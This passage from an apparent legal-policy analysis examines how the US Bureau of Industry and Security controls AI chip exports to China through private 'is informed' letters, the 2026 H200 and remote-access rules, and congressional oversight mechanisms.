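BIS sends companies several kinds of letter, but only an "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement by itself. According to the trade law blog CM Trade Law (2024), guidance that BIS published in July 2024 also covers "supplier list" letters, "red flag" letters and "Project Guardian" requests. BIS mostly uses these to alert a company to risky customers or orders, and expects the company to investigate.

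BIS does not publish the letters, so outsiders depend on the recipients to disclose them. A company listed on an American stock exchange will usually disclose a letter that threatens a large part of its sales, because investors could sue if it misled them. Nvidia reported its April 2025 letter under "Other Events", a heading for news that a company chooses to disclose. A privately owned company does not have this reason to disclose a letter, and a listed company may not disclose one if the sums are small. Nobody outside the government therefore knows how many letters BIS has sent. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2023) thought BIS was using them more often, to act ahead of its own efforts to regulate emerging technologies.

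### The August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD

On 26 August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a securities filing, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces in part. AMD reported a similar restriction on its MI250 chip the same evening, according to Fortune (2022).

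The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and connection speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", as Converge Digest reported. Nvidia did not give investors numerical values for these thresholds. It estimated that about $400 million of the sales it had forecast for that quarter were at risk.

BIS published a criterion six weeks after the letter, in the 7 October 2022 rule that set the 4,800 and 600 GB/s limits. Until then, a company designing a competing chip could infer the limits from the A100's specifications but could not check whether they applied to its own product.

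The letter could also have forced Nvidia to move some of its operations out of China. By 1 September, Nvidia had reported that the government had authorised it to continue the exports it needed to develop the H100, and to keep using its Hong Kong logistics centre for another year. A letter is much easier to adjust than a published rule, because officials deal with one company that knows exactly what it needs. But the same problem at a smaller company might have attracted less attention.

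### The April 2025 letter on the H20

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China and the rest of Country Group D:5, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. Nvidia (2025) disclosed this on 15 April, a day after learning that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said it was acting on the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

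Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and for purchases it had already committed to. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in its quarterly results. The loss was large because Nvidia had made the H20 for Chinese buyers and had few other customers for it. Publishing a proposed rule first would have let Nvidia cut its orders earlier, but also let Chinese companies buy as many H20s as they could before the controls took effect.

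The letter also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This filled a gap in the published test, which ignored both memory speed and the speed of connections between chips. But the wording is hard to apply, because it could mean that a chip needs a licence if it matches the H20 on either measure, or that a chip slightly slower on both might still need one if its combined speed is high enough.

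The Commerce Department confirmed on 15 April that the H20, AMD's MI308 and "equivalents" needed licences, according to Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. It did not give a numerical limit, which a chip designer would need to know. The following month, Reuters reported that the investment bank Jefferies had estimated the new limit on memory speed at 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second, less than half the H20's rate of 4.

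BIS does not appear to have since added the H20 test to the control list. A new chipmaker could correctly conclude from the published threshold that its product needed no licence, then receive a letter requiring one after spending years on the design.

### The May 2025 letters on chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out and test the billions of transistors in a modern chip. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens dominate the market. In late May 2025, BIS told all three they needed licences to supply this software to China.

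The law firm Kirkland (2025), citing Cadence's filing, reported that Cadence needed a licence for software and technology under codes 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China, or if a Chinese military user anywhere was involved. BIS had published both codes long before, so the letters introduced no new technical threshold. But exporters could normally send products under those codes to most Chinese customers without a licence, and BIS did not publish the new licence requirement.

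The companies found out at different times. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May, and Siemens said the government had informed the industry that day, but Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. That day it suspended the financial forecasts it had discussed with investors a day earlier, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Cadence called the requirements "complex" and asked BIS for clarification.

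According to Stocktwits' *Trump Administration Tells Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens To Stop Selling Chip Design Software*, Synopsys had almost $1 billion in annual sales to China at stake, about 16% of its revenue, and Cadence had $550 million, or 12%.

BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, also by letter, as Synopsys (2025) announced that day. Export Compliance Daily (2025) found the same withdrawal reported in Cadence's filing. The control on Cadence lasted 40 days.

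BIS had told Cadence that the exports posed an unacceptable risk of military use. But Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) described the ban as a response to China's delays in approving exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) also linked the withdrawal to a deal in which both countries eased restrictions. The military risk can hardly have disappeared in 40 days. Officials may have believed in the risk and still judged that rare earths mattered more, but the published record does not explain that choice. If BIS had needed to justify the control in a rule, it would have had more difficulty giving a military reason in May and dropping the control for trade reasons in July.

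### The 15% share of H20 revenue

In July 2025, three months after stopping Nvidia's H20 sales, the administration assured the company that it would grant licences for them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. President Trump confirmed the arrangement to reporters and said he had first asked for 20%.

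Very little about the arrangement was published. In its quarterly report that August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. Neither the government nor Nvidia appears to have released a contract, a formula for calculating the share or a record of any payment. The sums were probably small. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter ending in October 2025, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Even if a 15% share applied to all those sales, it would have come to about $7.5 million.

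Critics raised two main legal objections to the 15% revenue share. ECRA forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution bans taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. The revenue share also depends on the value of the goods.

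The government could reply that Nvidia had agreed to pay voluntarily, but that argument is weak if Nvidia could get the licences only by agreeing. It could also argue that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from any US state. That argument is stronger, but it would not answer the objection based on ECRA. Nvidia also had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened its market in China.

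Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, may have shared the doubts. In December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter considered the US government's share of H20 sales illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Palmer (2026), in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, quoted Meeks as saying that "they were trying to do something illegal". This is a political opponent's account of a closed interview, so it is weaker evidence than Teter's own words would be.

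By then, the main issue had shifted from the 15% share to the 25% of proceeds that the administration sought from sales of the more powerful H200. The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, reported that officials devised a 25% tariff after Teter warned that paying the government directly lacked a legal basis. A tariff applies to chips entering the United States, so it avoids the ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

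Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the bargaining in an interview under oath on 1 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the transcript three days later (*Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). According to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026), Huang testified that the President opened at 50%, that he suggested 15%, and that he accepted 25%.

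The stated reason for the H20 letter was the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and a payment does not reduce that risk. The administration separately argued for sales on the grounds that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument would justify granting licences with or without a payment.

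### Why licence decisions are secret

Even when BIS publishes a threshold, outsiders usually cannot see how it treats licence applicants. Section 1761(h) of ECRA requires the government to withhold licence applications, licences and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS can therefore refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for these records.

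Companies have good reasons to want their applications kept confidential. An application names the customer and may reveal prices, quantities and product plans that a competitor could use. Applicants might also tell BIS less if they expected their answers to become public. But these reasons are much weaker for totals, such as the number of chips BIS approved for China in a given quarter.

Congressional committees can obtain the confidential data, and a 2025 law requires regular reports to them. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence information for Nvidia and AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000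 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals took six months and that some went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Cameron put the number of approved H200s at nearly 580,000.

BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 74%, since applications can be pending or withdrawn, and an approved chip may never ship. Still, the figures show how hard it was to predict the scale of sales from the January 2026 rule. The rule set conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers, but BIS still decided each application case by case. It could have approved a few thousand H200s or several hundred thousand, and the public did not find out for ten months.

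BIS did consult some companies about the conditions it would attach to H200 licences. In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, sent a draft to Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter shared it with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the companies suggested edits. He then combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call to officials from several departments.

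The committee claims in a heading of its summary that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That somewhat overstates the testimony, which does not establish that BIS accepted any of the edits. Asking buyers whether they can comply with a condition is also sensible. But notice and comment would have given Nvidia's competitors and independent security experts the same draft, and let everyone read what Alibaba asked for.

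### Arguments for and against letters

Officials can send a letter within days of learning about a risk, before buyers have time to stockpile. They can also limit it to the company that makes the product, so thousands of other exporters do not have to study a new rule. A letter can stop the most worrying sales while BIS finishes drafting a rule.

BIS has used several letters as a bridge of this kind:

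| Letter | Related rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, to Nvidia and AMD | October 2022 chip rule | About 6 weeks |
| Mid-2023, to Nvidia, on some sales to the Middle East and elsewhere | October 2023 chip rule | A few months |
| November 2024, to TSMC, on advanced AI chips for Chinese customers | January 2025 foundry rule | About 2 months |
| April 2025, to Nvidia, on the H20 | None known | – |
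| May 2025, to makers of chip-design software | None; BIS withdrew the requirement | – |

The bridge argument fits the first three cases well, but not the two from spring 2025. After more than a year and a half, BIS had not published a criterion to replace the H20 requirement, and the software requirement ended in a trade deal. Because the EAR set no time limit on a letter, BIS can use one as a permanent substitute for a rule.

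Another drawback of this narrow targeting is that competing companies can face different rules. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia said a private letter still required it to get licences for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. A company building servers with Nvidia's chips could have sold to the same buyer, believing it needed no licence, although the security risk was identical.

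Secrecy seems to have protected very little in the H20 case. The product's name was public within a week, and its buyers presumably knew that deliveries had stopped. Section 744.23 also allows BIS to give the same kind of notice in the Federal Register. BIS could have published the bandwidth limits there with immediate effect, just as quickly as by letter, and every chipmaker would have known what they were.

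## The 2026 thresholds for H200 sales and remote access

BIS issued two major chip rules in 2026. The January rule made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent similar chips in other countries. Both set new numerical limits that took effect before the public could comment, and BIS never asked for comments on the January limits.

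### The January rule on the H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS then turned that decision into a general rule, which it filed for publication on the afternoon of 13 January 2026. The rule took effect on 15 January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications to send a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is below both of these limits:

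- a TPP of 21,000; and
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 GB/s, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

BIS's earlier published tests for AI processors did not include memory speed, which is partly why it had to control the H20 by private letter. The January rule includes memory speed, but only to decide how officials review an application. The October 2023 test still determines whether a chip needs a licence.

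The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries or to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. BIS did not explain this difference.

### How close the H200 and MI325X are to the limits

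BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. It did not give their specifications or explain how it arrived at 21,000 and 6,500. The manufacturers' published figures allow a reader to check:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
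| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

AMD's MI325X is less than 100 TPP below the limit, so BIS probably set the limit by rounding up that chip's TPP. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough for the H200 alone. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is well above both limits.

BIS described the rule as covering the H200 "and its equivalents", but the MI325X has about 32% more TPP and 25% more memory bandwidth. BIS had a good commercial reason to include it, since a TPP limit of 16,000 would have let Nvidia sell to China and kept out its main American competitor. But BIS did not give that or any other reason for including the chip. It justified the rule in general by saying that the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, added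 in a press release quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both arguments support selling some chips to China, but they would support a limit of 16,000 or 25,000 just as well.

### The conditions for case-by-case review

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that it meets a long list of conditions. Several are hard to interpret, and the preamble does not always match the regulation.

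The best-known threshold is the volume cap. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap also makes it pointless to design a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a product with no American sales could not be shipped there at all.

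In the regulation itself, BIS measures the cap in TPP and words it differently. The exporter must show that the total TPP of "advanced-node" chips going to China is at most half the TPP of "the same advanced computing commodities" shipped to American customers since the product's launch. Read literally, the total for China could include H20s, while the American total includes only H200s. It is also unclear whether the exporter has to count other companies' shipments to China. BIS presumably meant to compare the same chips in both totals, but an exporter who certifies the wrong figure could face penalties.

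The rule's summary and the regulation also differ on which chips qualify. According to the summary, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulation has no such cut-off, so a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 20,900 would seem to qualify under the regulation but not the summary.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Nvidia can assess delays from its own order book. Diversion is harder to rule out, because any factory time spent on a chip for China could in principle have gone to an American customer, and Nvidia does not control how its suppliers divide their capacity among other chip companies.

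An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test a sample of each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. Testing protects against an exporter relabelling a stronger chip as an H200. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends the easier review for its clients until they find another laboratory.

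The testing also has to happen in the "customs territory of the United States". Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so exporters have to import them into the United States before sending them to China, and would presumably owe a 25% tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* points out. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule and, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), uses the same performance thresholds. The wording about customs territory seems to rule out testing in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can handle imported goods without paying duty. BIS did not mention the tariff in the rule. Its reasons for requiring an independent laboratory do not explain why the testing has to happen in the United States, since a laboratory in Taiwan could also be independent.

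Finally, the exporter must show how the buyer will screen its own customers. It must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba runs a cloud service and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition might stop it from publishing a model trained on H200s. If BIS had taken public comments, someone could have asked whether it intended this.

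### What BIS approved under the rule

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications covering about 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). If all of those shipped, Nvidia and AMD would need American sales of about 1.76 million of the two chips to stay within the cap. They would have needed 6.8 million to ship the 3.4 million they had asked for. Outsiders cannot check whether the approvals were within the cap, because the American sales figures are in the confidential licence applications.

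The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. The Pentagon has listed all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The approvals do not necessarily break the rule's ban on military users, because a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting BIS's definition of a military user. But a reader of the January rule could easily have assumed that the ban covered these companies.

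Nvidia told Huamani and Rugaber that its shipments had been limited and legal, and that the review had taken more than half a year. It had stopped sending H200s to China by mid-November, though it still had approvals. A BIS spokesperson pointed to the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements" and said the department had been open with Congress about approvals and rejections.

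### The paperwork estimate

BIS estimates 28.3 extra hours of paperwork a year, but its own figures work out to 49.5 hours. The lower estimate matches 100 applications at 17 minutes each, so BIS may have used an old or mistaken time per form.

Even 49.5 hours is probably far too low. It assumes 29.7 minutes per application, BIS's standard estimate for its general form, but an H200 exporter also has to collect sales data, get security information from the buyer in China and arrange laboratory tests. BIS expected only a "minimal increase" in paperwork from reporting the test results, and it did not separately estimate the time for the other certifications. The prediction of 100 applications was more plausible. The approvals granted by May, about four months after the rule took effect, came from 21 applications, a rate of roughly 65 a year.

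### The November rule on remote access

The January rule covered chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy, but those companies could also rent computing power from a data centre abroad, and BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad already required a licence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but selling them to a company from another country that rented them to the same Chinese company often did not.

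The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the change a "logical extension of existing controls". The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

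Suppose a data centre company in Norway buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, so an exporter who knows of the plan needs a licence. If the company plans to rent out only 700, the total is about 11.1 million, and the new control does not apply. If it later raises the number to 1,000, it needs a licence itself, even if the original exporter did nothing wrong. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

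The new control also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts can normally fall outside US export rules, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed this allowance for the new control. Companies with shipments already on the way got a 30-day grace period if they met certain conditions.

On the day the rule was released, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as restricting sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but it covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. The mistake is understandable because the rule is 132 pages long, but companies had only three days to understand it correctly before it took effect.

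### What 12 million TPP covers

The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 330 B200s. It is also, perhaps by coincidence, just above the combined TPP of four of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 chips and have a TPP of about 2.88 million.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's background section that it is targeting a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of such models. These uses explain why large clusters worry the government, but they would justify a threshold of 6 million or 24 million TPP equally well.

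The number looks low if the main concern is training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS used as its threshold for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. They could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but leading models have improved a great deal since V3 came out in 2024. The number makes more sense if the concern is running models, because a few hundred chips can serve many users once someone else has trained the model. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals.

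BIS addressed that last problem with the idea of "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and their computing power counts together. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies exceed the threshold only if they are linked. Cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and move work around to avoid outages, so a company might link its sites for ordinary reasons and find that its entire network counts as one data centre.

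It also matters whether the rule counts customers at one site separately or together. If 20 Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their total is about 31.6 million TPP, but each company is far below 12 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest, which would make most sense if the rule counts customers together.

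A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because chips in different centres could not exchange data quickly enough, but it could run copies of a trained model at all ten.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption probably helps companies like ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which can need a lot of computing power outside China to serve foreign users.

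The exemption is also difficult for data centres to apply, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. The operator has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, but customers usually want to keep their work private. If a company uses 2,000 H100s for recommendations during the day and trains a model on them at night, the exemption should not cover the training, but the operator may not be able to tell without monitoring the customer's software. Cloud companies could have told BIS before the rule took effect which kinds of monitoring are practical.

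### The five added countries

BIS also added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data centre receiving them will have no Chinese customers. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Microsoft could therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while shipments to a Malaysian company's new data centre would require one.

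In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives one reason for all five countries, that they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a stronger claim because a country's risk could be above normal and still be acceptable with some extra checks.

The reasons for including Singapore and Malaysia are fairly easy to guess, though they don't explain why Brazil is on the list. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Singapore's government had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

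The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could receive a lower status in the US export control system, and that foreign companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List. To avoid this, a government would need to know which risks BIS saw and what would reduce them.

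The rule also gave chip designers fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that might have advanced chips made elsewhere. It had asked for comments on the earlier version almost two years before, and it tightened the presumption without first proposing the new text.

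### The 90-day demand on existing services

Some data centres were already renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security told them to obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

Comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to read them and change the threshold before the deadline. A data centre must also have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it. Licences for the H200 took more than half a year, and if BIS works at the same speed here, even a company that applied on the first day would miss the deadline.

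The legal basis for the demand is less clear than for the rest of the rule. BIS can require a licence for exporting a chip or transferring it within a country, but a data centre that keeps serving an existing customer with chips it already has may be doing neither. BIS threatened future restrictions, which suggests it wanted a way to pressure these companies without having to prove they had broken the law. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and a data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 guidance would have good reason to contest them.

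BIS asked the public about remote access in October 2023, so it also had three years to propose a threshold. It usually argues against prior comment on the grounds that buyers would stockpile. That argument is weaker for rented computing power, because BIS can cut off a rental with a later rule but cannot recall a chip that is already in China. Chinese companies could still have used a comment period to train more models, and they would have kept those models after losing access.

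### Who wrote the rule and who answers the comments

In its press release, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House group that advises the President on security, with writing the November rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and the Treasury is not among the departments that ECRA names for the Commerce Secretary to consult.

The press release is dated two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce's delay over Megaspeed. ABC News reported that President Trump acknowledged the tension on 16 November and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS may have named the authors to credit them, or to make clear that Commerce should not be blamed if the rule caused trouble, but the press release is too short to tell which.

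The rule may have been under way before the dispute became public. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported before the rule's release that a small group had been working on it in recent weeks. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive because of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, because BIS had been looking for a way to control remote access since 2023.

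Who chose the 12 million figure matters to anyone who wants to change it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the only agency named at the head of the rule. Comments go into its docket, and the two officials listed for general and technical questions both work there. If a data centre operator shows that the threshold is badly chosen, the BIS staff who read the comment may not know the reasons for the figure. They could ask the Treasury and the NSC, but the commenter would not know whether they had asked or what answer they got.

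The public may also find it harder to learn later how officials chose the threshold. The Freedom of Information Act covers BIS and the Treasury but not the NSC, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) that the NSC is not an agency under the Act. If the analysis behind the threshold exists only in the NSC's files, the public has no right to request it.

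Commerce will still run the new system. BIS decides licence applications, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Treasury has no formal role in adding them, according to the rule's summary. Officials who did not write the rule will therefore have to decide what "linked" and "significant" mean in practice, and they could apply the rule more loosely or strictly than its drafters intended.

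### Reactions to the November rule

Republicans in Congress who favour tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. The House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler had told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access, which may be why the new rule regulates the chips that go into a data centre instead of the rental service itself.

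Bessent, whose department had helped write the rule, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. He spoke a day after the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 approvals, so he was defending the January policy as well as the November one. Huamani and Rugaber reported that Chinese technology companies were preparing for damage to their AI plans.

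Industry lawyers mostly focused on how to comply. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally expected some of the changes, but that others were unexpected and would have major effects on many industries. It named the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as the main subjects for comments. It also advised companies to consider raising concerns with the government directly or through trade associations. A large cloud company can do this much more easily than a small data centre operator in Thailand.

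## What Congress, the White House, auditors and courts can still check

A data centre operator who thinks the 12 million TPP threshold is wrong can write to BIS, but BIS does not have to reply, and the operator cannot sue under the APA. Two congressional committees still hear about changes to chip rules in advance, the White House reviews drafts, and industry specialists advise on them. Government auditors can study the rules afterwards, and judges can intervene if BIS clearly breaks its own statute.

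### Advance notice to two committees

The section of the U.S. Code that exempts BIS from the APA also requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the EAR. The notice must explain the "intent and rationale" of the amendment. The committees can use the notice to ask how officials chose a number such as 4,800, which BIS has not explained publicly.

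The section sets no minimum notice period, so a notice sent the night before a rule's release would seem to satisfy it. The committees also cannot delay or block the amendment. The section does not require BIS or the committees to publish the notices, and BIS does not normally print them with its rules. Someone could request BIS's copies under the Freedom of Information Act, but BIS could withhold classified passages and internal deliberations.

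The requirement covers only amendments to the regulations. A private letter to one company does not amend them, so BIS did not have to notify the committees when it stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has a limited time to cancel the rule by joint resolution, which the Senate can pass by simple majority because the Act rules out a filibuster. ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Act. In May 2026, GAO applied the Act to BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

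The President can veto the resolution, so the Act is nearly useless against a rule that the current administration supports. If Congress had cancelled the January 2026 rule on the H200, the presumption of denial would have returned. But President Trump had announced the new policy himself, and Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

The Congressional Review Act works best just after the White House changes parties. Republicans controlled both chambers in early 2025 and could have cancelled the Diffusion Rule within months. But cancelling a rule also stops the agency from issuing one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The administration was planning a simpler replacement, and opponents could have argued that it was too similar.

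The Act also requires a 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. An agency can skip the wait if it finds good cause, and the President can waive it for national security. OIRA decides which rules are major, and the Act bars courts from reviewing how officials apply it. The Act also excludes rules aimed at particular companies, so it probably does not cover "is informed" letters.

### Licence data and testimony

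Since August 2025, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has also required Commerce to give Congress an annual report on some export licences. The report must list each application with the applicant, product, buyer, estimated value and decision. It must include the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify what happened to goods after export. The first report was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

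The report leaves out many of the sales Congress has been arguing about. It covers only buyers in a D:5 country that are on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military users. The Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military does not count, so Commerce can leave out licences for H200 sales to Alibaba if the company is only on that list. It can also leave out a sale to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, which is not a D:5 country.

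The public may see only the totals. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already have requested all of this information. The main benefit of the reporting requirement is that they no longer have to know what to ask for.

ECRA separately allows the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee to demand licensing records. The committee may disclose confidential information only if its full membership decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. In November 2026, Brian Mast published the approvals for about 879,000 chips, at least six months after BIS had granted them.

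Committees can also compel testimony. Lotz and Pantazi (2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*) reported that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he missed a hearing on 17 December. Senators wanted to ask him about reports that he had delayed action on chip smuggling. The motion passed by voice vote with no audible opposition, although Lutnick serves a president from the majority's party.

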